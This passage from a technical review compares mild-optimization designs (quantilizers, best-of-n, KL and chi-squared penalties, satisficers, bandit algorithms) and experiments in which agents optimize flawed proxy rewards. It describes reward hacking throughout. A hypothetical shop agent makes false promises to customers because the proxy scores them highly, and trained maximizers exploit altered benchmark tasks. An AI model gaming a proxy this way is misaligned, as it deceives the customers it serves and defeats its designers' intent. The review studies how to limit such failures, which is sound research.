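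The same counting applies to two competing products. One that picks the best of m draws has an m/(m + n) chance of outscoring one that picks the best of n on the proxy. A product that samples ten times as much as its rival therefore wins 91 per cent of comparisons, whether it takes 100 draws against 10 or 10,000 against 1,000. But if scores are normally distributed, its average lead falls from 0.97 standard deviations in the first case to 0.61 in the second.

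Beirami and colleagues also analyse rejection sampling, the usual way to build a quantilizer, under the name rewind-and-repeat. If a share w of draws passes the threshold, the agent's KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/w) and its win rate against that policy is 1 − w/2. At w = 0.1, it needs ten draws on average, diverges by 2.30 nats and wins 95 per cent of the time. Best-of-10 also uses ten draws, but it diverges by only 1.40 nats and wins 91 per cent of the time. Best-of-26 diverges by 2.30 nats and wins 96 per cent of the time. Rejection sampling therefore wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but less often for the same KL divergence.

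### The designs at equal KL divergence

A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference policy. If scores are normally distributed, it gains 2.67 standard deviations over that policy, while exponential tilting gains 3.03 at the same KL divergence. Tilting shifts the whole score distribution up by 1/β standard deviations without changing its width, at a KL divergence of 1/(2β²), so its gain is √(2·KL) standard deviations.

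| Design, at 4.6 nats | Average gain (standard deviations) | Multiplier on an option 5 standard deviations above the mean | Average multiplier over the agent's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01-quantilizer | 2.67 | 100 | 100 |
| Best-of-271 | 2.85 | 271 | 136 |
| KL-regularized agent, β = 0.33 | 3.03 | 39,000 | 10,000 |

No policy with the same KL divergence has a higher reward than the tilted policy, because the tilted policy maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, and the penalty is the same for all policies with equal KL.

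The KL-regularized agent gets its extra 0.37 standard deviations by choosing extreme options far more often. The reference policy produces an option at least 5 standard deviations above the mean about once in 3.5 million draws. The quantilizer chooses such an option about once in 35,000 decisions, and the KL-regularized agent about once in 40. If such high scores are errors in the proxy, the KL-regularized agent acts on those errors often. KL divergence alone is therefore a poor measure of how much harm an agent could do.

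### When more optimization lowers the true reward

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how the true reward changes as n grows. They rank answers by proxy score and check whether the true reward rises or falls at each end of the ranking.

| True reward at the bottom of the ranking | True reward at the top | Average true reward as optimization increases |
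|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Improves throughout |
| Rising | Falling | Improves, then declines |
| Falling | Rising | Declines, then improves |
| Falling | Falling | Declines throughout |

Reward hacking, the second pattern, is one of four possibilities under the paper's theorem, although the paper describes it as inevitable. It occurs in the shop, where the true reward rises through nearly the whole ranking and then collapses at the false promise. The average true reward from best-of-n peaks at 60.0 when n = 9 and falls to 31.9 by n = 100.

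The theorem is too general in stating that the average true reward has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.40 for a single draw, 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.05 for best-of-50 and 0.63 for best-of-1,000. The proof applies a result about averages of one fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Under that condition, a designer who can score a sample of answers on both proxy and true reward can find the best n and stop there, as Khalaf and colleagues propose.

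Best-of-Poisson approximates a KL-regularized agent without training one. Sampling from π* itself is impractical for a language model because Z sums over every text the model could write. Best-of-Poisson instead draws a random number of answers from the base model, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When the reward is an answer's percentile on the proxy, the method's KL divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward. Using percentiles also means that no answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as it was under the base model. But percentiles ignore how far apart two scores are, so an enormous score gets little extra weight, whether it is an error in the proxy or reflects a real benefit.

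### Proxy errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous ones occasionally occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value rises. The Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy almost always behaves like the reference policy but very occasionally picks an option with an enormous proxy reward.

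Suppose scores under the reference policy follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 2. An agent that copies the reference policy 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks from options that score more than 1,000 times the mean, has an average score of about 21 times the mean at a KL divergence of 0.096 nats. If it instead picks from options above a million times the mean, but only once in 100,000 decisions, its average score is still about 21 times the mean and the divergence falls to 0.00017 nats. Raising the penalty coefficient β does not prevent this, because the agent can always move to rarer and more extreme options. In the closed-form solution, the normalizing constant Z becomes infinite and no optimal policy exists.

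If those enormous scores are errors, customers gain nothing. The true reward stays close to the reference policy's average while the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Agents that accept anything above a threshold have the same problem. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the reference policy's. A quantilizer can still improve the true reward when q is moderate, but it selects almost entirely for error when q is tiny.

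Light-tailed errors are much less damaging if they are independent of the true reward. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an error, both normal with a standard deviation of 1. Tilting raises the average of each by 1/β, so half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, when both parts are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. In this case, a strong penalty only reduces the gain in true reward.

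Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. But a very high proxy score almost always comes from an option with a large error and a true reward between −1 and 1, so extreme selection can't raise the average true reward above 1.

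Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models and mostly found light ones. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama model were roughly normal. An adversarial search for high-scoring text raised the reward from an average of 0.33 to 2.24. A policy that used this text 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points for a large KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think that the error and the true reward probably depended on each other there, so light tails alone do not rule out such a fall.

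Bounded rewards, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, rule out this kind of failure, but the checker can still make errors. Capping rewards is less attractive where large payoffs are real. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Chi-squared penalties

A KL penalty grows with the logarithm of an option's multiplier, so a very large multiplier adds little extra penalty. A chi-squared penalty grows with the multiplier itself, because chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the average multiplier over the agent's choices, minus one.

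*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares the largest multipliers allowed by a KL penalty alone and by a KL penalty with a chi-squared term added. If rewards range from 0 to R, the limit is exp(R/β) with the KL penalty alone and 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, with the added term. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these expressions equal 22,026 and 11.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a minimum for the true reward that depends on χ². Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's behaviour, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations. Then

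true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

In the shop, ρ is 0.68. The table below adds an agent with a chi-squared penalty, tuned to match the KL-regularized agent's proxy score.

| Agent | Average proxy | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 73.5 | 2.11 | 8.1 | 48.6 | 62.2 |
| KL-regularized, β = 10 | 73.0 | 1.27 | 10.7 | 43.4 | 44.2 |
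| Chi-squared penalty | 73.0 | 1.66 | 5.7 | 52.8 | 56.8 |

The KL-regularized agent appears to be the closest of the three to the staff by KL divergence, but it is the furthest by χ², mainly because it makes the false promise 32 times as often as they do. The agent with the χ² penalty makes that promise 16 per cent of the time instead of 32 per cent, and is the only one with a guarantee above the staff's average of 50.0. It gives up no proxy reward to achieve this.

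The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate of ρ is. A designer who checked 100 of the staff's replies would have a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the false promise. In that case, the designer would conclude that the agent needed almost no restraint, because the correlation among the other nine replies is nearly perfect.

The tighter cap also prevents the agent from making rare successes common, as a quantilizer's cap does. In the right-or-wrong case with β = 0.1, a pure chi-squared penalty on the scale that Huang and colleagues use allows a multiplier of about 11. With that multiplier, an agent whose reference policy is right once in 10,000 attempts succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent under the KL penalty.

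Laidlaw and colleagues compared the chi-squared and KL penalties in five simulated tasks. In the language-model task, the average true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.37 for the reference policy. The difference between the two penalties was about as large as the variation between runs.

In a simulation of diabetes treatment, what the penalty compared affected the score more than whether it used KL or chi-squared divergence. The reference policy scored −72.6 (in thousands, with higher being better). An agent with a KL penalty on the insulin dose chosen at each moment scored slightly worse, at −73.4, because small changes in dose added up and moved patients' glucose far from its usual range. Penalizing differences in how often patients reached each condition and received each dose raised the score to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. An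 agent trained directly on the true reward scored −43.4, so the chi-squared agent achieved 86 per cent of the available improvement over the reference policy. An agent trained on the proxy with no penalty scored −599.

The results were much worse in a simulation of pandemic policy, where the best penalty achieved 21 per cent of the improvement available from training on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several coefficients and reported the best for each penalty, so a developer who had to guess the coefficient would probably do worse.

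### How much data the designs need

The average multiplier also limits how far an agent can exploit a proxy's errors. If the proxy has a root-mean-square error of ε over the reference policy's answers, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error over the agent's answers is at most ε times the square root of the average multiplier. This bound is 10ε for the 0.01-quantilizer and 100ε for the KL-regularized agent at the same 4.6 nats.

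Best-of-n can come close to this limit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-n earns at least 0.17 × √n × ε less true reward than a better policy, where ε is the proxy's typical error. With 10,000 draws, the shortfall is at least 17ε.

Designers can reduce ε by collecting more comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that their method, a one-line change to DPO, can match any chosen policy to within a given shortfall using a number of comparisons proportional to that policy's average multiplier. Matching a 0.01-quantilizer therefore takes about ten times as much data as matching a 0.1-quantilizer. Ordinary DPO can need enough data to cover every policy the model could learn, even when the policy worth matching is close to the reference. Their bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting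 how much data is needed. The method also requires a well-chosen β, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to find the ideal value from the data.

A KL penalty can also make learning faster. By the formula for J(π), an agent trained on slightly wrong rewards loses penalized score equal to β times its divergence from π*. For small errors, this loss is about the variance of the error divided by 2β. At β = 0.1, an error with a standard deviation of 0.02 lowers the penalized score by 0.002, and halving the error reduces the loss to 0.0005. Quadrupling the data typically halves estimation errors, which cuts this loss to a quarter. A maximizer can pick the wrong one of two nearly equal options, and its worst-case loss only halves with four times the data.

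This advantage applies to the penalized score. More data brings the agent closer to π*, but π* can still fall short of the best answer by up to β ln(1/p). To reach the maximizer's proxy score, a developer has to lower β as the data accumulates, and each reduction makes the agent more sensitive to the remaining errors.

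## What satisficing agents give up in theory and simulation

A satisficer needs only an aspiration level, not a penalty coefficient or a fraction q. A searching satisficer looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level, while a planning satisficer evaluates whole plans and accepts any whose expected score reaches it. With a well-chosen level, a searching satisficer can match a full optimizer when the comparison includes the effort of searching. A planning satisficer can lose everything if it settles for slightly less at every step.

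### A searching satisficer is a quantilizer

Suppose a searching satisficer draws options independently from the reference policy, and a share q of that policy's choices reaches the level. The agent takes an acceptable option a on the first draw with probability p(a). It goes on to a second draw with probability 1 − q, to a third with probability (1 − q)², and so on. Its total probability of ending up with a is

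p(a) × (1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …) = p(a)/q.

This is exactly the q-quantilizer's distribution, and the search takes 1/q draws on average. In the shop, 26 per cent of the staff's replies score 60 or more. A satisficer with a level of 60 is therefore a 0.26-quantilizer and looks at an average of 3.8 replies per complaint.

However, a quantilizer's designer sets the cap directly, at 1/q, whereas a satisficer's designer chooses the level, and the cap then depends on how often the reference policy reaches it. In the shop, raising the level from 60 to 75 raises the cap from 3.8 to 25, and a level of 80 gives a cap of 100. If complaints become harder to resolve, a quantilizer's replies get worse but its cap stays the same. A satisficer searches longer to keep its scores up, and its cap rises even though the designer has changed nothing.

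The match also depends on independent draws. An agent that keeps editing its last draft until the score passes will favour replies close to its earlier drafts, and the cap of 1/q no longer applies.

### The best level when search is costly

Suppose each draw costs c, in the same units as the score X, and the agent accepts anything at or above a level T. Its average score minus its average search cost is

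T + (E[max(X − T, 0)] − c)/q.

The expectation is the average amount by which one more draw would exceed the level, counting draws below the level as zero. The agent should raise its level if this expected excess is larger than c and lower it if the excess is smaller. At the best level the two are equal, so the second term is zero and the agent's net score is T. This is the same equation that sets the best q for a quantilizer's guarantee, with the search cost c in place of k.

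When scores are normally distributed and each draw carries a penalty of 0.01 standard deviations, the best level is about 1.94. The table compares it with two badly set levels and with agents that draw a fixed number of options and keep the best. All scores are in standard deviations above the mean.

| Agent | Average draws | Average score | Search cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, level 0.94 | 6 | 1.48 | 0.06 | 1.42 |
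| Satisficer, level 1.94 | 38 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| Satisficer, level 2.94 | 609 | 3.23 | 6.09 | −2.87 |
| Best-of-40 | 40 | 2.16 | 0.40 | 1.76 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.00 | −6.76 |

Forty is about the best fixed number of draws at this cost, but the satisficer does better than that while using slightly fewer. It stops early when it is lucky and uses the saved draws on harder cases.

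No other search method would do better under these assumptions. If the draws are independent and the agent knows the distribution of scores, its prospects are the same after every rejected option. It should therefore accept an option only if that option beats the fixed value of continuing to search, which is what a satisficer with the right level does. A full optimizer that counted its search costs would behave identically, so this satisficer gives up no performance.

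The best level depends on the cost of search. If a draw becomes ten times cheaper, the best level rises from 1.94 to 2.72. An agent still using the old level would net 2.28, which is 0.44 less than a competitor that had updated. A satisficer can therefore fall behind if computing becomes cheaper and nobody raises its level.

Much longer searches are worthwhile when payoffs are heavy-tailed. With the Pareto distribution from the quantilizer example and a cost per draw of one hundredth of the mean, the best aspiration level is 25 times the mean. The agent draws 2,500 options on average and spends half its winnings on the search. Even an aspiration level of five times the mean would give up most of the available net gain.

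### The best level when time is short

Search also takes time that the agent could have spent using a good option. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2026) models an agent with a fixed number of periods. In each period, the agent earns the reward of its current strategy, then keeps the strategy if the reward reaches its level and otherwise draws a new one. The paper's formula for the average reward assumes normally distributed rewards.

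An agent that accepts any reward keeps the first strategy it draws, and one that accepts none samples forever, so both earn the mean reward on average. Landgren and colleagues prove that the best acceptance threshold is finite and above the mean, and that it rises with the time available. The threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean for 100 periods and, by their formula, about 2.4 for 1,000.

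They also find that aiming too high loses more reward than aiming too low. With 100 periods, the formula gives an average reward of 1.66 standard deviations per period at the best level. Setting the level one standard deviation lower gives 1.17, and setting it one standard deviation higher gives 0.58. At the higher level, the agent fails to find an acceptable strategy in about 62 per cent of runs. A designer who is unsure of the distribution should therefore lean towards a lower level. The exception, which the paper takes from earlier work by Kohn and Shavell, is an agent that learns about the distribution as it searches, since what it learns can justify holding out for longer.

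Agents that judge themselves against successful rivals do much worse. In simulated groups of 100, some agents estimated the available rewards only from their own reward and those of agents doing better. Those that aimed above the average of those rewards were never satisfied. A firm could make the same mistake by basing its product's target only on market leaders.

The paper's model doesn't include clever search, and its authors expect that an agent that finds rare good options more easily should set a higher threshold. The threshold is also chosen by optimization, whereas economists usually use "satisficing" to mean following a rule of thumb. Someone has to know or estimate the reward distribution before a satisficer can perform this well.

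### Two kinds of regret

An agent often has to learn what its options are worth while using them. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which the agent picks one of several options at each step and sees a noisy reward. Ordinary regret adds up how far the average reward of each chosen option falls short of the best option's. Satisficing regret adds up the shortfall from the aspiration level S instead, so options with an average reward above S add nothing.

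Suppose four options have average rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An agent with a satisficing level of S = 0.5 that settles on the 0.6 option has no further satisficing regret, but its ordinary regret grows by 0.2 per step, or 1,400 over 7,000 steps. Low satisficing regret therefore guarantees a small performance loss only if S is close to the best available average reward.

Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, prove that satisficing regret can stay below a constant however long the agent runs, provided some option beats the level. Their algorithm, SELECT, works in rounds:

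1. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and picks one of the options tried, at random from the record of its choices.
2. It uses that option repeatedly to collect data.
3. It keeps using the option as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward stays at or above S. When the estimate falls below S, a new and longer round begins.

With a standard learning algorithm and a finite set of options, the bound on satisficing regret roughly doubles each round. Once the rounds are long enough, each has at most a one-in-four chance of ending and starting another. The bound on expected regret therefore roughly halves with each later round, and the total stays finite. For K options, total expected regret is at most about K/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δ is the gap between the best option and the satisficing level.

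Feng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than K/Δ in every case. Moving the level from 0.1 to 0.01 below the best option makes the bound about ten times larger. If the level is too high for any option to reach, SELECT's ordinary regret grows no faster than that of the learning algorithm it uses, again apart from logarithmic factors.

Earlier proofs needed stronger conditions. Michel and colleagues had proved that an algorithm called SAT-UCB has constant satisficing regret, but their guarantee weakens when some options fall just short of the satisficing level. Russo and Van Roy, who were among the first to define satisficing regret, studied rewards that count for less the later they come. Their agent has to know how far the satisficing level is below the best reward, and a real agent would seldom know this.

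### What the bandit simulations show

Feng and colleagues tested SELECT on the four options above with S = 0.7, over up to 7,000 steps and 5,000 runs. They compared it with SAT-UCB and with Thompson sampling, a standard optimizing method that picks each option about as often as its estimated chance of being best. The satisficing regret of SELECT and SAT-UCB barely grew after 2,500 steps, while Thompson sampling's kept growing. SELECT did best when it used Thompson sampling for its own first step.

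Only the best option reaches 0.7 in this test, and a wrong choice adds at most twice as much ordinary regret as satisficing regret. SELECT's ordinary regret must therefore level off too. In the long run, the satisficer has lower ordinary regret than the optimizer because it stops checking the alternatives. But if a fifth option had yielded 0.9, SELECT could have stayed with the 0.8 option and lost 0.1 per step indefinitely.

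When the researchers set the target S to 1.5, which no option can reach, SELECT with Thompson sampling had about the same ordinary regret as Thompson sampling alone. In a pricing simulation based on real avocado sales, SELECT beat all the other methods tested, whether or not the target was attainable. SELECT occasionally stays with a poor option for a long time, so some runs can go badly even when average regret is low. A modified version, SELECT-LITE, has fewer such runs but a higher average satisficing regret.

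Risk-sensitive satisficing is a simpler rule. It gives each option the value

(share of past trials) × (average reward so far − S),

and picks the option with the highest value. Suppose the agent has tried option A 80 times, for an average reward of 0.5, and option B 20 times, for an average of 0.4. With S = 0.3, A is worth 0.16 and B 0.02, so the agent stays with the familiar option. With S = 0.6, A is worth −0.08 and B −0.04, so it explores the less familiar one.

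*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* reports simulations of this rule with eight options, each giving a reward of 1 with a randomly drawn probability and 0 otherwise, averaged over 1,000 runs. With S halfway between the values of the best and second-best options, the rule had lower ordinary regret than SAT-UCB+, an improved version of SAT-UCB. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi had earlier proved that the rule's regret stays finite at such a level. But setting S there requires knowing the best option's value to within half its lead over the second-best, so the comparison favors the satisficer.

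With S fixed at 1.0, regret grew linearly. The number of trials times the shortfall from 1.0 is the number of failures, so the rule always picks the option with the fewest failures so far. If the eight options succeed 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 8/9 of the time, the agent eventually uses the best one in only 37 per cent of steps. It earns 0.67 per step, compared with 0.89 for an agent that always picks the best. Lowering S automatically based on the data brought regret below that of SAT-UCB+, although the finite-regret proof doesn't cover the adjusted rule.

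A level that is too low has the opposite effect. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) explains that the agent stops exploring once an option's value exceeds its level, and behaves more randomly as the level rises above every option's value. The paper's remedy for tasks with many steps is for the designer to set one overall target, from which the agent derives a level for each situation. That level starts near the target and moves towards the value of the best known action as the task goes on.

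In *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025) extended the rule to problems where the best option depends on the circumstances. They used a neural network to predict rewards and ran 100 simulations of 10,000 steps on each of two tasks, an artificial problem with four actions and the classification of space-shuttle sensor readings as normal or faulty. Their satisficer had the lowest regret on both, ahead of neural and linear versions of standard optimizing methods. However, they chose one of its components because it performed better than the alternatives, and the results they reported for those alternatives came from the same two tasks. This probably gave their satisficer an advantage over the baselines.

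### Plans that are good enough on average

A planning satisficer doesn't search at random, so we can predict little about what it will do from its aspiration level alone. In the shop, an agent could reach an expected proxy score of 60 by refunding the postage every time, for a true reward of 60. It could also reach 60 by making the false promise to 5 customers in 12 and asking the rest to wait, for a true reward of 25. Both plans meet the aspiration level equally well, so the agent would need a further rule to prefer the first.

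Setting the level just below the maximum doesn't guarantee good results either. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. If an agent gives up at most ε at every step, its total loss is at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

How serious this is depends on what ε measures. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the best possible discounted total is 100. An agent that earns up to 0.01 less than it could at each step loses at most 1 point of that total.

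But suppose the agent considers the whole future at each step and accepts any plan whose total is within 1 point of the best. It controls a machine that will earn 1 point per step once switched on. Switching it on now is worth 100 points and waiting one step is worth 99, so waiting is acceptable. The same comparison comes up at every later step, so the agent may wait forever and earn nothing, even though every plan it accepts is within 1 per cent of the best.

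Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use a stricter definition. Their ε-optimizer must come within ε of the best total, taking its own later behaviour into account, which rules out waiting forever. They show that this protection can fail if the agent can rewrite its own policy. A loss at step t is discounted by γ^(t−1) when valued from the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start may accept a loss of up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the limit reaches the full 100 points after about 460 steps.

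This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. Their model also leaves out people who could correct the agent along the way.

The same paper shows that a perfect maximizer whose reward is wrong by up to ε per step can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), although this loss doesn't grow over time. With an error of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, it can lose up to 2 points out of 100, twice the worst case for a satisficer that knows the correct rewards and gives up 0.01 per step. Making a satisficer's tolerance much smaller than the error in its proxy therefore gains little.

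### Passing an aspiration from step to step

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that keeps small losses from accumulating. The user specifies which expected totals are acceptable on one or more measures. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The planner never combines the measures into a single score to maximize.

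At every step the planner works out which average totals are still attainable and gives each possible next situation its own aspiration. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a good situation, where plans can earn between 40 and 120 on average, or a bad one, where they can earn between 0 and 60. The action can then earn between 20 and 90 on average. An aspiration of 55 is halfway along that range, so the planner sets the new aspirations halfway along each situation's range, at 80 for the good one and 30 for the bad one. These average 55, and the planner repeats the calculation in whichever situation it reaches.

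The user therefore knows in advance how much performance the agent will give up, at least on the planner's own measure. The action could have earned 90 with full optimization, so setting the aspiration at 55 gives up 35 points. The guarantee holds on average rather than in every run, depends on an accurate model of the environment, and applies only to finite tasks that never return to an earlier situation.

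Unlike a quantilizer, the planner has no built-in cap on unusual actions. Instead, a modest aspiration leaves it free to choose among acceptable actions, and Dima and colleagues use separate safety criteria to make that choice. An aspiration at the top of the range removes this freedom because only maximizing plans can meet it.

Computing time is unlikely to put such a planner at a disadvantage. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between situations. Each later decision takes time that grows linearly with the number of available actions and polynomially with the number of measures, but doesn't depend on the number of situations.

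## Experiments in which the reward is an imperfect proxy

Researchers can't determine from theory how often real proxies go wrong, or how much true reward a maximizer then loses, so they let an agent optimize one score and measure the result with a better one. In most of these experiments, the mild optimizer ends up with more true reward than the maximizer, so its performance cost is negative. Much of that advantage disappears if the maximizer stops optimizing at the right moment, and a KL penalty has often done no better than early stopping.

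### Quantilizers in three altered tasks

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three common reinforcement-learning tasks after altering each so that the agent's reward differed from the true reward.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer learned to do | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Finishing in as few steps as possible | Stay on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
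| Hopper | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance covered | Lean forward and fall over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a charge for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trap the ball between those bumpers | 380 |

The maximizer learned from the proxy reward by reinforcement learning, and an imitator learned to copy all the demonstrations. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a network to copy only the top fraction q, with values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey trained each quantilizer five times with different random seeds. These networks only approximate true quantilizers, because they learn from a limited number of demonstrations and copy them imperfectly.

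In all three tasks, the maximizer earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat it on true reward. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q were barely better than the imitator. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's abstract claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines, and the description published with the code says it beats both the imitator and the maximizer in every task, but Carey's own discussion of the results supports only the claim about the maximizer.

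In theory, the best result should have come in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where Taylor's guarantee applies, but it did not. A shortage of data may explain this. The top 1 per cent of the demonstrations is about 38 in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network trained to copy only four games is unlikely to play well, however good those games were.

The proxies were also unusually poor. Few designers would expect a robot to learn to walk by rewarding it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, trapping the ball is a clever way to score, and it counts as a failure only because Carey supposed that the designer disliked it. The experiments therefore show that restraint helps when the proxy is badly wrong, but not how much it reduces performance when the proxy is fairly good.

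### Softer selection among samples

Testing best-of-n takes less compute, because experimenters can vary n without training anything. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n samples at random, weighting each by exp(λ × score), rather than always keeping the top-scoring one. At λ = 0 it ignores the scores, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues developed a procedure called HedgeTune to choose n or λ. It works as follows:

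1. Score a batch of answers with both the proxy and the true reward, and convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
2. Work out how the average true reward of the selected answers changes as selection becomes a little sharper.
3. Stop at the setting where that change reaches zero.

For soft best-of-n, this is the setting at which the proxy percentile and the true reward stop rising together among the selected answers. The procedure requires some measurements of true reward, perhaps from a larger reward model that takes too much compute to use every time.

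In their first test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy exactly right except at the top of its range, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when this flaw affected only the top 5 per cent of answers, soft selection with the best λ got about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. At that size of n the flaw affects most choices, because a best-of-50 agent picks one of those answers 92 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for best-of-10.

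Their second test used small reward models as proxies, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, a larger model that supplied the true reward. In some versions, a quarter of the labels were wrong. In the runs where true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell, soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and avoided the later decline. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which discards the proxy. The main benefit of soft selection here was therefore that a developer could draw many samples safely, though a developer who already knew the best n could also avoid the decline.

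Soft selection can also do worse than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. In the shop, soft selection by raw score from a very large sample behaves like the KL-regularized agent, whose true reward never gets much above 52 at any β, while best-of-9 reaches 60.0. The false promise scores so high that any λ strong enough to favour the good replies also favours this bad one.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

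Another approach corrects the score and then maximizes it as before. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar the answer is. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and keeps the answer with the highest result.

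They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems, drawing up to 512 answers per problem. The true reward was exact, since each answer was either correct or not. The table gives the percentage correct at the best n and at n = 512. The last column is for an agent that ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer.

| Problems | Reward model alone | With caution | Familiarity alone |
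|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Ordinary best-of-n loses nearly 8 points on GSM8K when it samples past its peak, and it loses almost everything on BigBench-Hard. Caution prevents most of the loss on GSM8K but less of it on the two harder sets, where the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it gave the best results. Yu and colleagues trained the familiarity network only on GSM8K, so its success on the other two sets is some evidence that the method transfers to new kinds of problem.

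The gains are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Yu and colleagues report that caution improves accuracy on GSM8K by 4.2 and 15.5 per cent, but these are relative figures. The 4.2 per cent gain corresponds to 3.3 percentage points over the reward model's peak. The 15.5 per cent gain compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at n = 512. When both methods are measured at n = 512, the difference is 9.6 points. Yu and colleagues also describe caution's accuracy as rising steadily with n, although it falls by 1.5 points from its peak.

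In one example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and caution moved that answer to 996th. On another problem, caution moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The short answer also followed the required format, unlike the long one, so part of the gain may come from better formatting. The penalty has to be strong to have much effect. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 72.5 per cent with 20 per cent of the weight on familiarity, and 81.0 per cent with 80 per cent of the weight on it.

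Caution is a hybrid of a mild optimizer and a maximizer. Like a KL penalty, it discourages unusual answers, but it assesses each answer separately and does not limit how far the agent's overall behaviour can move from the reference policy. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes it less conservative than a chi-squared limit on the whole distribution, which treats unusual answers alike whether or not the reward model is likely to score them wrongly. The chi-squared method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* kept accuracy from falling as n grew, but by their account it seldom beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

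### Choosing a robot's movements

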